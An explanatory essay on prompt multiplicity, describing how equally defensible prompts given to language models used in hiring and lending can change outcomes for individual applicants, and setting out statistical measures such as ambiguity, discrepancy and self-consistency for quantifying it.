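# Prompt multiplicity and arbitrariness in AI-assisted decisions about people

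## How a prompt becomes part of a decision about a person

Organisations now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help decide who gets a job interview, who gets a loan and which complaints end in a payment. Each organisation has to write instructions for the model, and there is usually more than one sensible way to write them. Prompt multiplicity occurs when an organisation could justify several sets of instructions equally well, but they would give at least one person different outcomes from the same model. This recent term extends an older finding in statistics, that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, to organisations that no longer build the model themselves and mainly control its input.

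### What the model receives

A language model takes in text and continues it. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure is specific to hiring or lending. A bank can get an existing language model to assess loan applications by giving it a page of instructions, instead of fitting a conventional credit-scoring model to records of past borrowers.

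The prompt can be very short. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models for racial bias. Its system message (the standing instruction that precedes every case) casts the model as a hiring manager and requires a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The job posting and the candidate's profile follow. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed prompt for mortgage decisions, containing the applicant's income, the loan size, the ratios of debt to income and of loan to property value, two facts about the neighbourhood, and the nine standard reasons that American lenders report for denying a loan. The model has to give its decision on one line and its reasons on another. A bank could defend that format, but it could also defend the one used for a consumer loan in *White Men Without Degrees Receive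 the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), which requires a score from 0 (definite rejection) to 100 (definite approval).

Researchers wrote these prompts to test models. A working lender's prompt would probably be longer, but it would contain much the same elements, including the layout of the applicant's file, which is easy to overlook. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave models the same loan applications in several formats, including bare data fields, a string of short phrases and ordinary sentences. The choice of format affected both the accuracy of the predictions and the gap between men and women. The models tested are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones, but every lender still has to choose a format.

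A prompt is everything the organisation fixes when it submits a case to the model: the instructions, the criteria, the format, the order of any options and the form of the answer. The applicant's own text is not part of the prompt.

### From an answer to an outcome

The form of the model's answer determines what else is needed to reach a decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compares six forms for résumé screening: shortlist or reject, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. Only "shortlist or reject" is close to an outcome. A score needs a cut-off, a ranking needs a number of places, and a checklist needs a rule or a person to weigh the results.

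When a prompt asks for a score, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and no single number is right for every model. Roy and colleagues gave four models 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 gave an average score of 72.0 to one résumé that met every requirement for a job as a backend software engineer. After the researchers deleted three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5. But when they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. Going by the average scores, an employer who asked for a score and set the cut-off at 60 would reject the weaker candidate, and one who used the cut-off of 73 that suits DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reject even the candidate who met every requirement.

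When only a fixed number of applicants can be selected, the outcome depends on each applicant's rank. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, its report on automation in hiring. The ICO's *Key findings* include the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. A new prompt that adds five points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that adds five points to some scores and takes five from others can change the ranking, and each applicant who joins the shortlist then displaces another.

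The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that managers did not really make the decision about many rejected candidates, because managers with a large pile of applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers. Most of the employers nevertheless told the regulator that managers made the decisions and the tools only supported them. In one case study, the tool sorts candidates into red, amber and green. The manager is trained to review everybody, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may open some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. A manager who reviews this way can catch a candidate the tool overrated, but will seldom find one it underrated.

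### One application

Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, wants a trainee post in an insurer's claims department. She has a philosophy degree and two years' experience in a broadband company's call centre. Her application follows the process outlined in the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), with a language model doing the analysis.

Joan first answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. A fixed rule applies to each answer, with no judgement of her merits. The insurer's software then adds her CV to the prompt, which describes the post, lists four criteria (numeracy, attention to detail, clear writing and experience with customers) and calls for a single score out of 100. The model returns 64, and the cut-off is 65, so Joan's name goes into the red group. A manager with 300 other applicants to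 review confirms the rejection, and she is told by email.

Now suppose that the recruiter who drafted the prompt had put customer experience first in the list instead of last. The job description supports either order, and the insurer has no evidence that one picks better claims handlers. With customer experience first, the model returns 67 instead of 64, and Joan gets an interview. Neither score comes from misreading her CV, and no one at the insurer could point to an error in the 64 that the 67 corrects. The order of the list, which Joan never saw, is part of the reason she failed.

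The example depends on Joan being close to the cutoff. An applicant who scored 20 or 95 would probably get the same result either way. These numbers are invented, so we would need real data to find out how many applicants are in Joan's position.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations will typically come within 1% of the lowest error, each implying that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to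 a crime give very different accounts of it. Breiman worried that when several good models imply different explanations of the world, it is hard to know which to believe.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shifted the concern from models' conflicting explanations to their effects on people. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if competing models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions for the same individual. Their smallest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25, arranged so that no simple linear rule can get all four groups right. Four different rules each get 75 cases right, and each is wrong about a different group. The rules are equally accurate, but the choice among them determines which 25 people are misclassified. In real data on reoffending by criminal defendants, Marx and colleagues found a model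 that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction.

A developer who trains a model chooses the data, the settings and the random starting point. An organisation that rents a finished model makes few of those choices, but it does write a prompt. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) therefore applies the idea of multiplicity to prompts. Earlier research on "prompt sensitivity", the way small changes in a prompt can alter a model's output, had mostly looked for the most accurate prompts. Ganesh looks at prompts that have similar accuracy but disagree about individual cases. He also counts end users' wording as part of the prompt, which makes sense for a chatbot. In a hiring or lending screen, however, the applicant writes only the application, and the organisation writes the rest of the prompt and has to answer for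 it.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the clearest early demonstration that stable accuracy can hide unstable answers. On medical quiz questions, varying the structure of the prompt moved a model's overall accuracy by about half a percentage point but changed its answer on more than half of the questions. The questions it newly got right roughly cancelled out those it newly got wrong. The rate of changed answers should not be applied to job applicants, however, because the models were old and got fewer than a third of the questions right. Two sets of answers can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so a weak model's answers can vary far more than a strong model's. The study does not estimate how often a current model would change its answer about Joan.

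*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), which reviews 80 papers, distinguishes choices that developers make for an effect they understand, choices they make because everyone else does, and choices they make without knowing the effect. In a prompt, an instruction to disregard career breaks has a purpose, a scale from 0 to 100 is mostly custom, and the order of Joan's four criteria may be accidental. Many real choices are a mixture of these, which is partly why it is hard to say when an organisation has acted arbitrarily.

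### Five reasons for a different outcome

Suppose Joan applies to the insurer again six months later and gets an interview. At least five things could explain this, and they would all look the same to her.

The insurer may have changed its prompt. If the model, her CV and the facts about her have not changed, and the insurer could justify both prompts equally well, this is prompt multiplicity.

The model may also have given a different answer though nothing else changed. Language models often select the next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable word, and Agarwal and colleagues, who ran small models on their own university's hardware, treat the results as fixed for a given prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, are more cautious because two of the online services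 they used added randomness that they could not switch off. Roy and colleagues submitted every résumé 20 times at temperature 0 to allow for such variation. Caution seems right for any organisation that rents its model over the internet. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a new prompt raised Joan's score from 64 to 67 or whether the old one would also have given 67 on a second try. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measures random variation in a single fixed model separately from the effects of the order of options and of rewording that preserves the meaning.

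The model may also change, either to a new one or to a new version of the old one. Predictive multiplicity originally concerned differences between models. The insurer may not have made the change itself, since suppliers update their models. In an interview for AIhub's *Studying multiplicity* (2026), Ganesh describes a loan applicant who hears that a better credit score is needed, spends months or years improving it, and returns to find a different model in place. Differences between models may also affect people by influencing a human decision-maker. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a test of this in a college admissions field experiment, which randomly assigned reviewers to see the score from one of two equally accurate models.

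Joan may have rewritten her CV, perhaps changing "answered customer calls" to "resolved 40 complaints a week", with no change in what she had done. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that screeners could be fairly good at ranking stronger candidates above weaker ones and still be quite sensitive to such changes in presentation. Two simple word-matching methods were much steadier, with flip rates of about 4% and 5%, but a steady screen can still be consistently wrong. Sensitivity to the applicant's wording is a fairness problem, and it favours people who know how to write for automated screening. It differs from prompt multiplicity because the applicant's input has changed.

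Finally, Joan may have passed an insurance exam in the meantime. In that case the outcome changed for a good reason, because a screen is meant to respond to qualifications. A system that ignored the exam would be more stable but worse at screening. MiniMax-M3 showed this unhelpful stability when its yes-or-no answers stayed the same after three required qualifications were removed from the engineer's résumé.

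These causes can combine, and a rejected applicant cannot tell them apart. The organisation often can, by keeping the model version, the application and the cut-off fixed, running each prompt several times, and checking whether the outcome still depends on the prompt.

Suppose the prompt alone changes the outcome. Joan's rejection then seems arbitrary, because it rests on a choice that the insurer could just as well have made differently and that has nothing to do with her ability to handle claims. But any selection process contains such choices. An exam board could have set other questions, a different recruiter could have opened her file, and a cut-off has to fall somewhere. Is her rejection arbitrary in a way that matters morally or legally, or only in the way that every close decision is?

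## When two prompts are equally defensible

Whether Joan's rejection was arbitrary depends on whether the insurer's two prompts were equally good. If putting customer experience first picks better claims handlers, the 64 came from the worse prompt and her rejection was an ordinary mistake. If the insurer had decided that numeracy matters most, her rejection followed from a policy, which she may dislike but can at least dispute. Her case is an example of prompt multiplicity only if there was no reason to prefer one order of criteria over the other.

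Ganesh and colleagues put the definition in symbols. For a model G, there must be at least one case x and two prompts p₁ and p₂ in a given set such that

G(p₁(x)) ≠ G(p₂(x))

This is easy to check once someone has chosen the set. Choosing it is harder, because a bad enough prompt could reject anyone. Ganesh and colleagues used quiz questions with known answers, so they could look for prompts of similar accuracy. Decisions about people need a broader standard. The defensible set contains the prompts that an organisation could justify equally well for a stated purpose, given the evidence it has.

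### Three tests

Three questions help to compare two prompts:

- Do they have the same meaning? They do if a competent person would read both as asking the same question and applying the same criteria with the same weights.
- Do they perform equally well on the stated purpose, such as finding people who will handle claims well?
- Do they have equal support from the organisation's policy, meaning that its job description, lending rules or complaints handbook favours neither?

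Performance and support determine whether both prompts belong in the defensible set. Comparing the prompts' meanings shows whether a changed outcome reflects a different policy or no policy at all. Two prompts can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

Prompts with the same meaning can perform very differently. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the better of two résumés, or to abstain if the candidates were equally qualified. They used three wordings and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs with the original wording, 87% with a language model's rewording and 69% with a human's rewording. Nearly all the extra failures were abstentions. GPT-5 scored 94% with all three. Two prompts that perform equally well on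 one model may not do so on another, so an organisation has to check again when the model changes. Performance can also change when the wording stays the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, adding the markers that a chat model expects around its instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's success at ranking candidates from 62% to 78%.

Prompts that perform equally well can also set different criteria. An insurer might find as many good claims handlers with a prompt that favours speed as with one that favours patience, though it would hire different people. A lender's prompt that marks applicants down for their neighbourhood might predict repayment as well as one that ignores neighbourhood, even though the lender's rules forbid marking people down for where they live.

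Equally defensible prompts can also perform differently. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that when the model Mistral labelled texts by their stance on abortion, it labelled 37.1% as "against" with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correct figure was 67.5%. A researcher without the correct labels could have defended either prompt.

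Support is also difficult to verify. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) discusses companies that put their content rules directly into a prompt. These companies can tell whether the model applies the rules as intended only by looking at its decisions, usually by comparing them with human experts' decisions. So an organisation that wants to know whether its prompt matches its policy often ends up measuring performance.

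### How equal is equal performance?

Palla and colleagues also give an example that nearly passes all three tests. They used a dataset of 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform and had GPT-4o-mini sort requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating. One prompt changed the punctuation of the policy and another condensed it. Their accuracy was 78.90% and 78.97%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.631), yet they gave different answers for some of the same requests. However, a gap that chance could produce may not show that the prompts are equally good.

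Suppose the insurer has 500 old applications for which it knows the right decision, and prompt A gets 80% of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty that comes from testing on a sample:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.5 points, so A's accuracy on all such applications could plausibly be from 76.5% to 83.5%. Suppose prompt B gets 82% right. If the insurer treats the two figures as if they came from separate samples, the margin on the difference is about 4.9 points, so a two-point gap is very little evidence that B is more accurate.

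A paired comparison, which looks at the two prompts' answers to each application, is sharper. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams: a ten-point lead means more if both students sat the same paper. When the decision is yes or no, exactly one prompt is right wherever they disagree, and the applications on which they agree cannot separate them. Say A and B disagree about 30 of the 500, with B right on 20 and A right on 10. That is the same two-point gap, but the margin is now

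1.96 × √((0.06 − 0.02²)/500) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Prompt B's accuracy advantage could plausibly be anything from about zero to about four percentage points. Because the range just includes zero, the difference is not significant by the usual convention. This does not show that the prompts are equally accurate, since a four-point advantage fits the data as well as no advantage does. Over 10,000 applications, four points would mean 400 more correct decisions.

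To support a claim of equality, the insurer should decide in advance how large a difference it will ignore, then check that the whole range falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests like this. The limit depends on what is at stake, and discrimination law has its own standard for when one practice is as good as another. Small limits require a lot of data. Even if A and B had tied, with 15 disagreements going each way, the margin would still be 2.1 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 2,300 applications. The margin also grows with the number of disagreements, so the prompts that change the most outcomes are the hardest to prove equal. If the prompts disagreed about 150 of the 500 applications and still tied, the margin would be 4.8 points.

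Running each prompt several times helps by averaging out run-to-run variation. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also repeating each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Adding near-copies of the same case helps much less, because five versions of one CV give less information than CVs from five independent applicants. Miller found that ignoring this overlap can understate the uncertainty by a factor of three.

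### When nobody knows the right answer

These calculations assume that somebody knows which decisions were right. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it rejected would have repaid. This is especially damaging to a paired comparison, because the people who might have a complaint are those the current prompt refused and the alternative would approve, and the lender never learns which prompt was right about them. It eventually learns this only for loans that the current prompt approved and the alternative would refuse.

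Employers also never see how rejected applicants would have done, and they rarely have a valid measure of merit even for the people they hire. Castleman and colleagues cite an investigation of 18 companies that sold pre-employment assessments. Only one had published studies validating its models. Researchers often use human ratings or past hiring decisions instead, but those may contain old prejudices. Two prompts could reproduce the judgments of the insurer's former managers equally well but differ in how well they identify good claims handlers.

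Castleman and colleagues address the lack of correct answers by constructing pairs of candidates whose relative qualifications are known. They started with 186 job advertisements, listed the required and preferred qualifications in each, and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then removed one to three requirements to create a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to create a stronger one. A candidate who has all of a rival's qualifications plus another relevant one should win, even if an employer values some qualifications more than others. The researchers also made pairs with equal qualifications, which differed only in wording and in names or awards that suggested a race and gender, and the model should abstain from choosing between them.

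They tested nine models on 6,809 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the stronger candidate 96% of the time, but only about 90% of the time when the two differed by a single qualification. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in fewer than half of those close pairs, mostly because it abstained. When they built the pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit, scores fell by nine points on average. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but an employer can still run the same test on whatever model and prompt it uses.

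The method is much better at exposing a bad prompt than at proving two prompts equal. Joan has experience with customers but no particular record in numeracy, while a rival might have a mathematics degree but no experience with customers. Neither has everything the other has, so the test provides no right answer for this pair. The order of the criteria is likely to matter in such cases, and two prompts could both get a perfect score and still select different people for interview.

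### Five hard cases

Statisticians face a similar problem in multiverse analysis, where they analyze a study in many reasonable ways to see whether its finding holds up. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes the steps: list the choices, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard implausible combinations and run the rest. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) show why discarding matters in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They simulated a study in which the true effect was 0.20. Mechanically combining every option gave 1,216 analyses with a median effect of 0.01. After they removed the options they had reason to think worse, 12 analyses remained. Similarly, an auditor who added poor prompts to the defensible set could make a sound screening system look arbitrary.

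Del Giudice and Gangestad also distinguish options that we have reason to believe are equivalent from options we merely cannot rank. Choosing between equivalent options should make no systematic difference, but the choice may matter a lot when we cannot rank them. An organisation that has never tested its prompts usually cannot rank them, and should not describe them as equivalent.

A changed line break is the simplest case. It adds no criterion, and no sensible hiring policy could favour one version over the other. If both versions perform equally well, a changed outcome is arbitrary. But the result for Llama's chat markers shows that formatting can affect performance, and an organisation should drop a format that performs worse.

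Reversing the answer options, from "shortlist or reject" to "reject or shortlist", also keeps the meaning the same. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options of a medical question, one version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer with the order, while another kept giving the same wrong answer. In a hiring screen, a model that tends to pick the first option will shortlist more people when "shortlist" comes first, so the insurer should check how many people each order accepts. If Joan is shortlisted because the whole screen became more lenient, the order of the options has changed the insurer's standard, which the insurer should have set deliberately. If she replaces someone else on the shortlist, the change looks purely arbitrary.

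"Must have two years' experience" and "should have two years' experience" are different policies. The first excludes everyone with less experience, while the second lets other strengths compensate. If the job description makes experience essential, the "should" prompt is a drafting error, not a defensible alternative. If the job description lists experience without saying how much it matters, and the evidence favours neither reading, both prompts are defensible. If switching between them then changes an outcome, the change reflects a real difference in policy, but whoever wrote the prompt chose the policy rather than the insurer.

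Asking a model for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes-or-no answer keeps the criteria the same, but the insurer now sets the standard for acceptance by choosing a cut-off, where before the model set it. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that matches a model's own yes-or-no answers differs from model to model, so an insurer that picks 65 because it sounds reasonable may unknowingly adopt a much stricter or looser policy. Changed outcomes are better evidence of arbitrariness if the insurer sets the cut-off so that both forms accept the same number of people, and the two forms perform equally well.

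The last case is the role the prompt gives the model. One prompt tells the model that it is a recruiter, and another that it is a senior HR expert. Neither adds a criterion, but a reader might reasonably expect a senior person to be stricter, or more willing to overlook a missing qualification. The two roles reflect different policies if the organisation's rules give senior staff discretion that recruiters lack. Most organisations probably have no such rule and choose the title because it sounds likely to improve the answers. In that case, unless testing had shown that one title worked better, Joan could fairly say that her result depended on a job title unrelated to the post.

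### Would a careful organisation find one best prompt?

A sceptic could reply that two prompts seem equally defensible only because they haven't been tested enough, and that a careful organisation would keep testing until one proved better. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) strongly supports this view. It proves that when two equally accurate models disagree substantially about many people, the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them.

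Suppose a lender applies Roth and colleagues' procedure to two prompts that each estimate applicants' chances of repaying. The lender first collects the applicants to whom prompt A gives a much higher chance than prompt B. If A's estimates for this group average 90%, B's average 80%, and 82% of the group repay, then A's estimates are too high. The lender lowers them by 8 points for this group, which makes A's estimates more accurate overall. It then looks for another group on which the two sets of estimates disagree and repeats the process. Roth and colleagues show that the process soon ends, with two sets of estimates that nearly agree about almost every applicant.

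This is a good reason not to accept large disagreements as unavoidable. A lender with plenty of repayment records has little excuse for keeping two prompts that differ widely about thousands of people. But the procedure needs outcomes for the people in dispute, and a lender doesn't know whether those it turned away would have repaid. The procedure also guarantees only that the two prompts will agree, not that they will be right, so a third prompt could disagree with them and start the process again. And estimates that nearly agree can still lead to opposite decisions, since 79.5% and 80.5% fall on different sides of a cut-off at 80%. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which reconciling the estimates alone makes the resulting decisions worse. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some people will remain in dispute, and suggest spending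 more time on their cases or giving them the benefit of the doubt.

The organisation could reasonably choose whichever prompt scores highest in its tests, but that prompt may have come first by luck. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) points out that a model slightly less accurate on the data used to build it may do as well or better on new data, which is why researchers usually keep every model within a small tolerance of the best. Which prompt is best also depends on the aim. The human rewording made Gemma worst at choosing the stronger candidate but best at recognising equal ones, abstaining correctly in 89% of equal pairs, against 37% with the original wording. An employer that sends ties to a manager might prefer the rewording, while one that wants a quick ranking would not.

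Testing should leave fewer defensible prompts, and an organisation that skips the tests cannot claim that its prompts are equally good. But testing will seldom leave only one. An insurer that hires a few dozen trainees a year will never collect enough evidence to tell whether customer experience should come first or last in a list of four criteria, and it still has to list them in some order.

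## Measuring how many people are affected

If several prompts are still equally defensible after testing, an organisation can run the same applications through each one and compare the outcomes. Researchers summarise this comparison in four main ways. For the same results, one method can give 10% and another 40%, so it helps to know what each one measures.

### Ten applicants and three prompts

Suppose ten people apply for five posts. A1 to A5 are qualified and A6 to A10 are not. The employer has three prompts, and each selects five people. P1 wrongly rejects A1 and selects A6, P2 wrongly rejects A2 and selects A7, and P3 wrongly rejects A1 and selects A7. Each prompt is therefore 80% accurate.

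| Applicant | Qualified | P1 | P2 | P3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | reject | select | reject | 1/3 |
| A2 | yes | select | reject | select | 1/3 |
| A3, A4, A5 | yes | select | select | select | 1 |
| A6 | no | select | reject | reject | 1/3 |
| A7 | no | reject | select | select | 1/3 |
| A8, A9, A10 | no | reject | reject | reject | 1 |

All the formulas use dₖ(i, j), which is 1 if prompts i and j give person k different outcomes and 0 if they give the same outcome. Let n be the number of people.

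Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome is not the same under every prompt:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ dₖ(i, j)

The maximum is 1 for anyone who gets different outcomes from at least one pair of prompts. That is true of A1, A2, A6 and A7, so ambiguity is 40%. An employer would use this measure to find out how many applicants' results depend on which prompt it happened to choose. Marx and colleagues, who proposed ambiguity and discrepancy for comparing models, think the people affected should have a say in the choice.

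Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose outcome would change if the employer replaced its current prompt with another in the set. If the current prompt is P1,

discrepancy = maxⱼ (1/n) Σₖ dₖ(1, j)

Switching from P1 to P2 changes four outcomes, while switching from P1 to P3 changes only those of A6 and A7. The discrepancy from P1 is therefore 40%. From P3 it would be 20%, because switching from P3 to either other prompt changes two outcomes. This measure suits an employer that plans to rewrite its prompt and wants to know the maximum number of results that could change.

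The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy take the maximum in different places. Ambiguity allows a different pair of prompts for each person, whereas discrepancy requires a single replacement prompt to produce all the changes. The two are equal in this example, but they can differ widely. In Marx and colleagues' example of four rules that each misclassify a different quarter of 100 cases, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. The two measures can also rank real datasets differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found the highest discrepancy in data on rearrests, but the highest ambiguity in data on sleep apnoea.

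Pairwise disagreement is the share of people who get different outcomes from two prompts, averaged over pairs of prompts:

pairwise disagreement = average over pairs i, j of (1/n) Σₖ dₖ(i, j)

P1 and P2 lead to different decisions for 40% of the applicants, and P3 differs from each of them for 20%. The average across the three pairs is 26.7%, which an auditor would use to describe the typical effect of choosing one prompt over another.

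It is also possible to calculate disagreement for one person at a time, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) does for models. Subtracting that figure from 1 gives the person's self-consistency, the probability that two different prompts give the same outcome. This is the measure that a rejected applicant like Joan Petrie would care about most. If s of the r prompts select her,

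self-consistency = 1 − 2s(r − s) / (r(r − 1))

The formula comes from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to models trained on different samples of the same data. For A1, one of three prompts leads to selection, so self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 1 × 2)/(3 × 2) = 1/3. This matches the table, where only one of the three pairs of prompts, P1 and P3, gives A1 the same outcome. The two prompts in a pair must be different. If an auditor could draw the same prompt twice, the figure for A1 would be 5/9. With many prompts and two possible outcomes, self-consistency cannot fall much below one half, the level at which choosing a prompt at random is like deciding by coin toss.

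The ten applicants' average self-consistency (100% minus the pairwise disagreement) is 73.3%, but individuals can differ a lot from the average. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on a well-known set of records about criminal defendants, and self-consistency was about 50% for nearly a quarter of the defendants.

### What the figures leave out

None of these measures shows whether the outcomes are correct. A qualified applicant whom every prompt rejected would have a self-consistency of 1, the same as A3. Self-consistency also doesn't show whether most prompts selected or rejected an applicant. If eight of ten prompts select one applicant and two of ten select another, both have a self-consistency of 0.64. An employer should therefore also record the share of prompts that selected each person.

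Ambiguity counts both people who gained from the employer's choice of prompt and people who lost. If the employer uses prompt P1, applicants A2 and A6 get posts that another prompt would have denied them. Only A1 and A7 miss out on posts that another prompt would have given them, and of those two, only A1 is qualified.

When places are scarce, pairwise disagreement can be low even if changing the prompt changes many of the people selected. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 posts, and switching prompts replaces 50 of the 100 people selected. The decision changes for 100 applicants, 50 who lose a place and 50 who gain one, so pairwise disagreement is only 1%, even though half of the successful candidates are different. The share of selected people who would lose their places is more informative in such cases.

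Since one of two yes-or-no prompts is wrong wherever they disagree, the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues express this as a limit on discrepancy:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error rate + tolerance

The error rate is that of the current model or prompt. The tolerance is how much worse an alternative can be and still count as equally good. P1 and P2 reach the limit of 40% because they make mistakes about entirely different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a related finding that models trained independently disagree about as often as they are wrong. By these rules, two 90% accurate screens would typically disagree on about 10% of applicants, and never on more than 20%. Two prompts for the same model would probably disagree less than two separately trained models, since they are likely to share more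 mistakes.

Ambiguity has no such limit. If five prompts each misjudged a different fifth of the applicants, each prompt would be 80% accurate, but ambiguity would be 100%.

### More prompts, more ambiguity

Ambiguity never falls when an employer adds a prompt to the set. People who have already received both outcomes stay in the ambiguous group, and others join it if the new prompt gives them a different outcome. With only P1 and P3, ambiguity is 20%, and adding P2 raises it to 40%. A fourth prompt that wrongly rejected A3 and wrongly selected A8 would raise it to 60%.

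Suppose instead that the fourth prompt gave the same outcomes as P1. Ambiguity would stay at 40%, but pairwise disagreement would fall to 23.3%, and A1's self-consistency would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. In their review of research on multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues list ambiguity and discrepancy as measures that cannot fall as the set grows, and self-consistency as one that can rise or fall.

The effect on ambiguity can be very large. Suppose each person has a usual outcome, and each prompt independently departs from it 5% of the time. Two prompts give a person different outcomes when exactly one of them departs, which has a probability of

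2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, use the same calculation, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1, for models whose training includes random noise to protect privacy. For ten prompts to agree about someone, either none of them or all of them must depart from the usual outcome. Ambiguity is therefore

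1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 40%

| Number of prompts | Pairwise disagreement | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 23% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 92% |

The prompts in the bottom row are no less reliable than those in the top row. There are simply more of them.

In practice, departures probably cluster on borderline applicants. If 81% of applicants get the same outcome from every prompt, and a coin toss decides the outcome for the other 19% each time, pairwise disagreement is again 9.5%, but ambiguity reaches about 19% with ten prompts and stays there with fifty. Chance alone then decides the outcome for nearly one applicant in five, whereas in the first case every applicant bears a small risk. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by plotting ambiguity against the number of prompts.

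The complaints in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* are closer to the second case, although that study mostly varied the complainant's wording. GPT-4o-mini gave two versions of the same complaint different answers about paying money 3.8% of the time, and 14.6% of complaints got mixed answers across 36 versions. If the answers that differed from a complaint's usual one had been spread evenly and independently, about half of the complaints would have got mixed answers.

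In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that depends less on a single unusual prompt or model. They calculate a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models whose decision differs from the majority's, and count only the people whose ratio is above a chosen threshold. In the example with ten prompts and a 5% departure rate, 40% of people get a different decision from the majority's on at least one prompt, but fewer than 9% do on two or more. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and an organisation could choose a high one to make the problem look small.

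### Reporting how the prompts were chosen

An ambiguity figure means little unless the auditor also reports the number and source of the prompts. An employer could get a reassuring figure by testing three near-copies of its own prompt, and a critic could get an alarming one by testing fifty.

Testing only some of the possible prompts will tend to understate ambiguity, just as Marx and colleagues warn that testing only a sample of models does. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the set was too narrow. But a fairly small set can give a close estimate. In one dataset of criminal defendants, they found an ambiguity of 48% with 500 models, compared with 52% in a complete set of more than two million.

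Variety among the models or prompts tested seems to matter more than their number. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues missed much of the true disagreement when they trained 10,000 models on the same sample, but found most of it when they trained 200 models on resampled data. If the same is true of prompts, ten that differ in the order of criteria, the format and the role they give the model will reveal more disagreement than a hundred that differ only in punctuation.

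An auditor should also explain which prompts they left out and why. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found that ambiguity and discrepancy both varied considerably with the performance measure used to select the competing models. A lender that accepts every prompt with similar overall accuracy may find a different number of affected borrowers than one that accepts every prompt that ranks borrowers equally well.

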